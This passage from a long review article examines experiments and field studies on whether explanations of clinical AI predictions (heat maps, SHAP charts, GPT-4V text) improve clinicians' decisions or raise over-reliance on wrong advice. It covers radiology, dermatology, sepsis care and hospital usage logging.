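| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, with short reasons | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then a diagnosis | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

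Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw little or no explanation (p = .040). This looks like the clearest evidence so far that an explanation can improve decisions, though some of the gain may have come from better diagnoses. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses, making it right in one more case out of 20. A radiologist who followed it in that case would gain five points without learning anything from the reasoning.

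To separate the two effects, the researchers kept only cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all formats or wrong in all formats. The radiologists' accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the basic output, and the researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning. They note that this analysis leaves out cases in which the model's help made more difference. A regression on all the cases, which adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, still favoured the reasoning (p = .016). In another regression, which adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, the reasoning's advantage over the basic output fell just short of significance.

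A cleaner experiment would show every group the same diagnosis but only some groups the reasoning. However, a hospital choosing between the two outputs would care about the full 7.2-point difference, whatever caused it. The radiologists' ratings would not have helped the hospital choose, because all the groups found the model about equally helpful.

### Better for some clinicians, worse for others

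Average accuracy can hide opposite reactions, as the average ratings of CORONET did. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of the head. They read 65 images without the model, again with its estimate, and a third time with an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation showed parts of training images that resembled the new one.

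The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate (p = .008), then to 14.3 with the explanation (p = .6). The second p-value comes from a test that treats the two rounds as if different people had taken part. The paper also lists each person's change, which allows a better calculation. The average improvement from the explanation was 1.4 days (95% confidence interval: 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse).

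Six people did better with the explanation and four did worse. These are some of the individual results:

| Participant | Agreed with the estimate alone | Agreed when it had an explanation | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 98% | −7.1 days |
| 1 | 29% | 37% | −7.1 days |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | −1.1 days |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | +0.4 days |
| 8 | 97% | 69% | +4.4 days |

Participants 4 and 6 agreed with the model every time in both rounds, yet their errors changed by up to a day, so changes of that size mean little. Participants 0 and 8 had larger changes. Participant 0 said the explanation had improved their trust and understanding, and began to follow the model almost every time. Participant 8 lost interest in the model because of the explanations and stopped revealing its estimates.

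The explanation's effect on both participants seems to have depended on whether it made them follow the model. Following it was usually a good idea because the model's average error was only 9.4 days. With a less accurate model, the same explanation might have harmed participant 0 and protected participant 8.

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether age, experience, earlier opinions of AI or other characteristics predicted who would benefit, and found none that did. People who rated the explanations as more helpful afterwards had generally improved more (r = −0.74 between the rating and the change in error), but a hospital could only collect these ratings after introducing the display. No group saw the estimate twice without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of the variation in improvement was noise.

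The task was also unfamiliar, so participants may have relied on the model more than they would in their usual work. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare it with a growth chart, and these participants had no training in judging age by eye.

### Five gains, six without an effect and two losses

In their 2026 scoping review, Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the model alone.

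"No effect" here often means that researchers did not detect one. The neurosurgeon study would be counted as "no effect", although it could easily have missed a gain of two or three points. The count also leaves out the size of the gains and losses, so five against two is weak evidence that explanations help on average, though it does show that improvement can't be assumed.

The type of explanation may account for some of the differences. In one reviewed study, explanations of individual predictions improved performance more than a description of the whole model. Two others compared different ways of explaining an individual prediction and found no difference in performance.

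*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Several studies linked better decisions to explanations based on similar examples or on medical concepts. Heat maps and other attribution methods more often improved clinicians' opinions of the system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Example-based explanations still warrant caution, since those in the ultrasound experiment did not significantly improve the average result.

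Both reviews count small samples as a weakness. Jackson and colleagues' minimum of 30 participants would rule out the insulin, sleep and ultrasound experiments. Ud Din and colleagues gave every study with fewer than ten clinicians a high risk of bias, regardless of its design. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but eight clinicians can't represent a profession, even if each makes hundreds of decisions.

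### From images to patient records

Most of this evidence comes from images, while the interfaces described earlier mostly explain predictions from patient records. Of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, 29 used images or video, 12 used written cases and four used heart tracings. The experiments above have a similar imbalance:

| Study | Material | Clinicians | Further gain from the explanation |
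|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Brain scans | 35 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Scans with a short description | 101 | 7.2 points, partly from better predictions |
| Nicolson and colleagues | Ultrasound images | 10 | 1.4 days, not significant |
| Kraft and colleagues | Overnight sleep signals | 8 | About 30% in one comparison, using different patients |
| He and colleagues | Patient records | 8 | 0.12 units of insulin, not significant |

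Jackson and colleagues warn that results from studies of image reading may not apply to other tasks. Reading an image depends more on searching for something visible, whereas diagnosis from a patient's history depends more on forming and testing hypotheses. Even a prediction shown without an explanation may have a different effect. The neurosurgeon paper contrasts its result with that of a psychiatric study based on medical records, in which a model that outperformed clinicians did not help them choose treatments more accurately.

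The explanations also differ. A heat map points to a place that the doctor can inspect immediately, but it doesn't name what is there. A bar chart of contribution scores names factors such as lactate or valve disease, so the neurosurgeons' main complaint wouldn't apply, but the clinician still has to check the value in the record. The success or failure of a scan explanation is therefore not good evidence of whether a chart linked to the original readings would work.

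The lessons about study design still apply, because practice, anchoring and the choice of patients affect any experiment of this kind. Of the studies in the table, only the insulin study tested all three conditions on patient records, and it had eight participants. None of the evaluations of RetainVis, VBridge or AICare included all three conditions.

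## Testing what clinicians do when the prediction is wrong

Explanations are meant to help clinicians catch wrong predictions, for example by showing that the model used something irrelevant. But the neurosurgeons' experiment included only three wrong predictions, and the test of Doctor XAI included none. To measure this benefit, researchers have to include wrong predictions on purpose and report results separately for right and wrong ones.

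### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong predictions that clinicians follow. The under-reliance rate is the share of correct predictions that they reject. In this invented example, clinicians answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the model is right about 80 of them:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
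| Wrong predictions followed | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 75% |
| Right final answers | 72 + 8 = 80 | 76 + 5 = 81 |

The explanation made clinicians worse at catching the model's errors, which it was supposed to help them do. They caught eight of the 20 errors without it and only five with it. A study that reported only accuracy would miss this and show a slight improvement.

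The result also depends on how often the model is right. If p is the share of correct predictions, the explanation changes accuracy by 0.05p − 0.15(1 − p), which is zero when p is 75%. If clinicians behaved the same way, accuracy would rise by three points with a model that was right 90% of the time and fall by three points with one that was right 60% of the time. Researchers can therefore make the same explanation look good or bad by choosing how many errors to include, which is another reason to report both rates.

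A clinician who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone, so agreement doesn't by itself show over-reliance. To identify over-reliance, researchers need to know what clinicians decide without the model, either from the same clinicians before they see the prediction or from a comparison group.

### Heat maps that showed the model looking at bones

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA in which explanations had a good chance of exposing errors. They deliberately trained some models to be biased. One of these, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

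In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without a model, then six with predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps with the predictions.

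| | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without a model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and adding heat maps reduced that loss by about two points. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit is possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

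By these figures, clinicians working without heat maps would lose accuracy overall if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model.

Jabbour points out that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A clinician who sees highlighted ribs and vertebrae, for example, still has to work out that the model is relying on age. Each participant also saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. A chart of contribution scores would be more direct because it would list "age over 80".

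### Wrong advice about antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations that named the features. In the study, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician chose five times without advice, eight times with a correct recommendation and four times with an incorrect one. Five experts had rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best), and the clinician's score was the rating of the chosen drug.

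The recommendations came with one of four explanations:

- none
- a placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes
- four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the recommendation
- rules that experts use when prescribing, such as preferring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with incorrect advice |
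|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice. Correct advice did not significantly improve this score, but incorrect advice lowered it to an average of 0.299 (p = .002). Scores were lowest when incorrect advice was explained with items from the patient's history, the kind of explanation most like a SHAP chart. These scores were significantly below those without advice (p = .004), but the four explanations did not differ significantly from each other. The experiment therefore shows that this explanation did not protect clinicians from wrong advice, but gives only weak evidence that it made the effect of that advice worse.

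Under-reliance was a bigger problem here. Anyone who followed a correct recommendation scored 1, so the average of 0.384 on these decisions means that clinicians rejected at least 62% of the correct recommendations. Some of the alternatives were also reasonable choices, but the simulated system alone would have scored 0.667, compared with the 0.356 that clinicians scored with its help.

Jacobs and colleagues labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model to keep participants from forming an opinion about the system's reliability. This reduces confounding in the comparison, but clinicians who use one model every day could learn when to ignore it.

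### Agreeing with 86 of 100 predictions

In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, reviewed records of patients who had come to the emergency department with covid-19. The model predicted whether each patient needed to be in hospital or could recover at home. Every clinician saw five correct predictions followed by five wrong ones, each with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the variables depend on each other).

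The ten clinicians agreed with 86 of the 100 predictions, and none agreed with fewer than 70%. The paper doesn't report agreement separately for correct and wrong predictions, but 50 of the 100 were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they also agreed with at least 36 of the wrong ones (72%).

This is alarming, but it doesn't show that the explanations caused the agreement. There was no group without explanations, and nobody recorded what the clinicians would have decided alone. A prediction also counted as wrong if it differed from what doctors had done during the pandemic, even though either decision could have been reasonable for a borderline patient. Comments from two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked suggest that the wrongly predicted cases were harder. Participants also saw all the correct predictions first, which may have increased agreement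 by giving them a good first impression of the model.

One of the two clinicians spent longer on the patients' details when the prediction was wrong, perhaps sensing that something was unusual. Both still agreed with 90% of the predictions.

### Skin lesions: lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, describes a larger test. The researchers asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, and randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the model was right about ten of them.

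| Display | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the model's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that also processes images | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the best overall result but, as in the invented example above, reduced accuracy the most when the model was wrong. Compared with the plain prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong (p = .035). It would therefore lower overall accuracy if the model were right less than about 58% of the time.

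GPT-4V interpreted ambiguous features in the photograph to fit the predicted diagnosis, and rarely invented features. For example, when the model called a harmless but irregular mole melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Many irregular moles have mismatched halves, and readers without training could not tell that this was weak evidence of melanoma.

A separate group of 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph themselves, choosing from hundreds of possibilities. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the model and about 33% of the time with it. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the model's errors.

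The low starting accuracy makes this conclusion doubtful. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time can lose at most 11.5 points, however often they follow wrong advice. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to another because the model suggested it has relied on the model, but their accuracy has not changed. The share of physicians who adopted the model's wrong diagnosis would have been more informative.

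The study also classed people as deferential if they were right only when the model was right. But a physician who ignored the model and had an 11.5% chance of being right in each case would miss two wrongly predicted cases 78% of the time, and could be classed as deferential. Medical students doing the same task were deferential slightly more often than physicians (p = .037). This is better evidence that expertise protects people from deferring, though the same classification problem affects the comparison.

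In HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a news report on the published version, clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 points with the written explanation, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .27). With the written explanation, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the model.

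### Negotiating over sepsis treatment

Intensive care doctors treat sepsis with fluids and vasopressors, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. Researchers therefore can't always label dosing advice as right or wrong, and clinicians can accept some of it and reject the rest.

Sivaraman and colleagues, in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), tested how clinicians respond to advice from the AI Clinician, a model trained on past patients' records. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They chose four patients for whom the model's advice differed from what most doctors had done. Twenty-four intensive care clinicians treated the first patient without advice, the second with a written recommendation, the third with a recommendation and a SHAP chart, and the fourth with a chart of alternative treatments.

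Participants chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. They would have chosen it 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so most of the agreement would have occurred without the model. The SHAP chart raised the system's usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale (p = .018) but did not make participants more likely to follow the advice.

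The four patterns mentioned earlier were not equally common:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Decided alone, sometimes with more doubt after seeing the advice |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted part of the advice, such as the fluids but not the vasopressor |
| Consider | 3 | Followed all of the advice when unsure and none of it when confident |
| Trust | 2 | Always accepted at least part of the advice |

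Clinicians negotiated in several ways. One physician agreed with starting a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another was happy to let the system set the exact amount of fluid after agreeing with the general plan. Clinicians were more willing to accept unexpected advice for patients who seemed stable. Eleven said they would collect more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to test whether fluids would help.

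In these decisions, a clinician can accept the fluids and reject the vasopressor, so an over-reliance rate can't classify the advice as simply followed or rejected. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) instead measured doses on a continuous scale, with 86 intensive care doctors each prescribing for 16 patients. The advice influenced doctors, but the explanation had no additional effect. Compared with prescriptions for the same patients without advice, fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml per hour with the model's recommendation and 85 ml per hour with a recommendation and a list of important features.

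Doctors who found the explanations more useful did not follow explained advice more closely. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it measures influence but not over-reliance.

### What physicians looked at when the advice was unsafe

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the same research group (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) later tested how physicians respond to dangerous advice in a simulated intensive care ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. They asked 38 physicians to treat six patients with sepsis. For each patient, physicians prescribed doses, saw a recommendation with four explanations and could then change their prescription. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two involved extreme doses. The researchers also asked physicians whether they would stop the recommended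 treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If over-reliance means failing to stop unsafe advice and under-reliance means stopping safe advice, the rates were 17% and 29%. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes physicians who would not have stopped the treatment themselves but asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

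These physicians did much better than the clinicians in Pavia, partly because an extreme dose is easier to recognise than a wrong decision about a borderline patient. Physicians would probably miss smaller errors more often. Everyone saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

Eye-tracking glasses offer some indirect evidence. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the 19 physicians whose glasses worked. Their gaze settled on the screen with the advice an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = .002). The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, which was not a significant difference.

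The researchers take this as a sign that explanations did not help physicians avoid bad advice. But attention to the explanations rose by about 25%, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and the study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Physicians also did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice, which is more telling. They seem to have recognised the advice as wrong from what they already knew, without investigating why the system had suggested it.

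Physicians' ratings of the explanations did not match how much they had looked at them either.

### Asking for a judgement first

One way to reduce over-reliance is to hide the prediction until the clinician has entered a decision. Xu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning participants to decide before or after seeing the model's output. Those who saw the output first later decided again without it, so everyone made two decisions about each photograph.

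The order made no significant difference to final accuracy, for lay people or physicians. Seeing the output first increased the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 percentage points among lay people and by 19 points among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations. The increase among lay people was not significant after adjustment for their characteristics, and the measure of deference has the weakness described above. The paper calls this "clear evidence" for asking people to decide first. That claim is too strong, although an effect in that direction is plausible.

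Physicians who decide before seeing the advice can still let unsafe recommendations through. All the physicians in the simulated ward prescribed first, and they failed to stop about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Deciding first can also anchor physicians to their initial judgment and make them more likely to reject good advice, as may have happened with the neurosurgeons.

The extra step also takes time. This may be acceptable for a cardiologist who has to form an opinion about the patient anyway, but it makes no sense for a system that monitors a whole ward, because its purpose is to flag patients nobody is currently thinking about.

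Xu and colleagues suggest a less demanding version for clinicians but did not test it. The system would give a short reason in routine cases and show more evidence when its diagnosis differs from the clinician's. This fits what the referring physicians wanted from CheXplain.

### Showing uncertainty

An interface could also warn clinicians when the model's confidence is low. This works only if confidence is lower when the model is wrong. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, the top recommendation always had a predicted success score between 0.70 and 0.80, whether it was correct or not, so the scores could not have helped anyone find the errors. A model that has wrongly learned to associate age with pneumonia may likewise predict pneumonia with high confidence for an 85-year-old who does not have it.

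Suppose the software in the invented example marks the model's 30 least certain predictions, which include ten of its 20 errors. Clinicians check the marked predictions carefully and follow only three of those ten errors. But the lack of a mark reassures them, and they follow eight of the other ten. Over-reliance falls only slightly, from 60% to 55%, and clinicians have to recheck 20 correct predictions to achieve this.

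In the skin-lesion study, lay people using the plain display saw the model's confidence, but their accuracy still fell by 14.6 points when the model was wrong. No comparison group saw predictions without the confidence figure, so we can't tell whether hiding it would have made accuracy fall further.

The chart of alternative treatments in Sivaraman and colleagues' study ranked five treatments by the model's score and showed how often doctors had chosen each one for similar patients. It conveyed uncertainty by showing that the model often gave several treatments nearly the same score, which a single recommendation would hide. Clinicians liked comparing the options, but they rated cases as harder with this chart than without any advice (by 1.08 points out of seven, p = .003). That may mean they were thinking more carefully, but the difference could also have arisen because the chart always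 came last and with a different patient. Three participants worried that showing what other doctors had done would teach beginners to copy common mistakes.

### Training and second opinions

The clinicians in Pavia watched a video about the model and how to read each explanation, and they knew that some predictions would be wrong. They still accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. General instruction like this is evidently not enough to stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, though they might have accepted even more without it.

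Knowing more about machine learning may simply make people follow the advice less. In Jacobs and colleagues' study, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate. This is a correlation between survey answers, so it doesn't show what a course on machine learning would do. But a course that only teaches scepticism could reduce over-reliance by increasing under-reliance, and hospitals would need to measure both to detect this.

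More specific training seems more promising. Festor and colleagues suggest a short briefing on what the system can and can't do, partly because two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in when the nurse in the simulation argued for unsafe advice and let the treatment go ahead. The researchers think a briefing could have prevented this, but they did not test one.

Asking a colleague is another safeguard that physicians already use. Physicians in the simulation wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, in 57% after unsafe advice and in 36% after safe advice, so the additional requests came where they were needed. Junior physicians asked far more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Second opinions take up a senior doctor's time, though, and physicians in the simulation only had to say they wanted one. Juniors might ask less on a night shift when the only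 consultant is at home.

### How reliance changes with use

Participants in these experiments judged between four and 17 cases each, so the results mostly reflect first impressions. Clinicians who use a model for months might learn when to ignore it, or they might stop checking its predictions. Between a sixth and half of the predictions in the experiments were wrong. If a hospital's model is wrong less often, clinicians may become less watchful than these participants were.

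Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of decision support, about half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use a system. The paper proposes separating four effects. In this invented example, four groups of clinicians judge their 200th patient:

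| Help from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time with this patient | 76% |
| With every patient so far, including this one | 72% |
| With every patient until this one | 66% |

The immediate effect of the model is 76 − 70 = 6 points. The habituation effect, the change from getting used to the model, is 72 − 76 = −4 points. These add up to a global effect of 2 points. The skilling effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points, so clinicians who lost access to the model did worse than those who never had it. An ordinary trial would measure only the 2-point global effect, and its designers might try to improve the model when the problem was that clinicians had stopped checking it.

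To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi would randomly assign some clinicians to have the model throughout, some never to have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. This design needs more clinicians to estimate the global effect than a trial that compares only "always" with "never". Measuring habituation separately for wrong predictions would require even more clinicians, since each sees only a few wrong predictions.

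## Putting the interface into hospital care and measuring its use

Most of the experiments described so far, including those with AICare and the insulin system, used past or invented patients. To find out whether clinicians use an explanation, a hospital has to record what they do during ordinary care.

### What to count

The table below shows five measures of use for the invented cardiology clinic in a month when 400 patients had a predicted risk of 20% or higher.

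| Measure | Result | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician opened the prediction | 320 of 400 patients | The software may open it automatically |
| Clinician opened the explanation | 48 of those 320 | Two enthusiasts may account for most of the 48 |
| Viewing time | Median of 9 seconds | An open window doesn't mean that anyone is reading it |
| Clinician ordered an ultrasound that day | 30 of 48 with the explanation opened, 136 of 272 without | Clinicians may open the explanation for patients who already worry them |
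| Use lasted | Explanation opened for 15% of patients in month 1 and 4% in month 6 | Clinicians may have learned what the explanations usually contain |

Clinicians ordered an ultrasound for 63% of patients when they opened the explanation and 50% when they didn't, but the explanation may have had no effect on any of these orders.

Total views are also hard to interpret without a denominator. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* reports a three-week log from 2020, in which hospital software displayed a model's scores in 1,122 patient lists and 3,374 reports on single patients. List views tended to rise, while report views tended to fall. Clinicians may have lost interest in the reports, or the hospital may have had fewer covid-19 patients, as the paper suggests. The log covered views of the prediction, not of an explanation.

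### A simple log

For each prediction, the software could save:

- the time, a code for the patient, the predicted risk and the version of the model
- the contributions available to the clinician, in order
- the time at which anyone opened or closed the prediction or the explanation, and that person's role
- any relevant order within an agreed period, such as an ultrasound within 24 hours.

The software has to save the first two items even if nobody opens anything, because they supply the denominator. It should also stop the viewing timer after perhaps 30 seconds without activity, because a single screen left open could otherwise add an hour to the recorded viewing time.

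If an explanation panel is always visible, the software has no action to log when a physician reads it. Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, describe a chest X-ray prototype with an overlay that physicians could switch on and off. The overlay marked only the patches that together accounted for 90% of the risk score. The physicians liked the switch, and in a hospital the software could also log each press. The researchers tested the prototype in interviews, not in patient care.

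Managers should probably see results only for groups of staff, because clinicians who think someone is checking on them may open the panel just to appear diligent.

### Randomising only the explanation

A usage log can't show whether the explanation changed a decision. To test this, a hospital could show every clinician the prediction and randomly choose which clinicians can also open the explanation. Randomising patients instead would be simpler, but a clinician could learn from one patient's explanation that the model relies heavily on age, then apply this to a patient whose explanation is hidden.

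Both groups should have a button that opens a panel of the patient's measurements, but only one group's panel should include contribution scores. Otherwise, any benefit might come from having the measurements in one place rather than from the scores. The researchers would need to follow up patients who had no ultrasound, because without follow-up a missed case of heart failure would look like a correct decision to wait. As in the laboratory experiments, they should report results separately for right and wrong predictions.

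The main difficulty is that many clinicians won't open the explanation panel. Suppose they make the right decision for 80% of patients with the prediction alone and 85% when they also read the explanation. If they read it for every patient, the sample-size formula from the neurosurgeon example gives about 900 patients per group. If they read it for only 15% of patients, the average improvement falls to 0.75 percentage points, and the trial needs about 44,000 patients per group. Both figures would be higher after accounting for the fact that decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar.

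Comparing only the patients for whom clinicians opened a panel can bias the results, because clinicians soon learn which version they have, and those with scores may open the panel for different kinds of patients. It makes more sense to log panel use for a few months before the comparison, and to redesign the panel if hardly anyone opens it.

### A pilot in a Taiwanese emergency department

In *Deep Learning for Emergency Department Sustainability*, Juang, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe a small pilot at a hospital in Kaohsiung. Their model predicts which patients will return to the emergency department unexpectedly after going home. The left side of the screen lists SHAP scores, and the right side shows the patient's details, vital signs and medication history.

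The data covered 184,653 patients, 8,837 of whom returned. The model had an AUROC of 0.853, identified 72% of the patients who returned, and had an accuracy of 84.6%. These figures imply that only about one in five of the patients it flagged would return, so a physician would need some way to decide which warnings to take seriously.

The explanation may not help much with this. In the paper's example, it attributed 85.3% of the prediction to "Subjective", the physician's own free-text notes. Physicians thought this made sense because patients with severe conditions or complex family histories tend to have longer notes. But a score for the whole note can't show whether the model responded to its length or its content.

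Juang and colleagues surveyed the participating physicians about the system's usefulness and credibility. The physicians said it identified high-risk patients they might have overlooked, despite some false alarms. They also said it reduced their mental workload because they no longer had to compare information across several hospital systems. The right side of the screen alone could explain the reduced workload, and the hospital could have built that part without SHAP or even a prediction.

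The account of the pilot doesn't include the number of physicians or how often they opened the explanation. It provides useful early feedback on the design but no evidence of sustained use.

### TREWS: explanations that few had time to explore

TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University, has much better evidence of use. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a 285-bed hospital.

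When TREWS raises an alert, its page in the record system lists the measurements in the model and puts a star beside the most important ones. The software chooses these using a form of occlusion, replacing each value with the population average and calculating how much the predicted risk changes. Users don't see the scores or the ranking.

The interviewed clinicians did not see understanding the model's calculations as a main reason for using it. Some wrongly thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds. Other demands on their time limited how much they could explore features such as the importance of each measurement. They said their trust in the system came from seeing how it behaved with different patients, from colleagues' recommendations, and from studies of its performance.

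Henry and colleagues also report figures from two years at five hospitals:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 31,591 |
| Alerts that a clinician evaluated | 89% |
| Alerts evaluated within one hour | 53% |
| Alerts evaluated within three hours | 73% |
| Evaluated alerts confirmed as sepsis | 38% |

The 89% response rate is much higher than the 6–45% that Henry and colleagues report for most such systems. But it measures responses to the alert, and a clinician could complete the evaluation form without looking at the stars on the same page.

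The interviews may also understate the value of explanations. They would have excluded any clinicians who had stopped using TREWS because they couldn't understand it, and people can't always tell what influenced them. Still, the interviews are better evidence about adoption than a survey about a hypothetical system, because these clinicians used TREWS in their daily work.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites a study of more than 590,000 hospital encounters in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on TREWS alerts within three hours. Clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so some of the difference may reflect which patients they responded to quickly. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the stars.

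### Sepsis Watch: a system without explanations

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch uses a deep network to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the hospital launched it in November 2018 after more than two years of preparation. The interface shows each emergency patient as a card coloured by risk but does not explain the colour. Specialist nurses elsewhere in the hospital watch the cards, check the records of high-risk patients and phone the emergency physician.

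*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with seven physicians and eight of these nurses, held at least four months after Sepsis Watch launched. Four of the 15 had helped develop the system. The nurses liked it and found it accurate, while the physicians trusted it less. Sepsis Watch shows that a hospital can run a system without explanations, but it doesn't show that clinicians would choose to use one, because watching the cards was part of the nurses' job.

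The lack of explanations did cause problems. When physicians asked why a patient who didn't look septic was at high risk, the nurses had no answer. One physician's explanation, based on experience, was that ordering blood cultures seemed to trigger a call about an hour later. If so, the model was partly detecting the physician's own suspicion of sepsis, as RetainEX may have done with prothrombin time.

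### What the field evidence leaves open

Hospital leaders seem more worried about explanations than the users of TREWS were. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a study of 21 leaders at 15 American medical centres, who described more distrust, confusion and difficulty with interpretation for machine-learning tools than for rule-based ones. The leaders' concerns may reflect what stops clinicians from accepting a new system, while the TREWS interviews reflect why they keep using a familiar one.

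At one American health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The acknowledgment rate for TREWS was far higher, but the two systems also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support, so comparing them can't show whether the interface caused the gap.

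Few studies measure the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. None of the field studies described here gave some clinicians an alert with an explanation and others the same alert without one. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found 64 studies that reported explanation methods, but few that linked the explanations to clinicians' behaviour or use in practice.

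### Separate screens, late warnings and changing explanations

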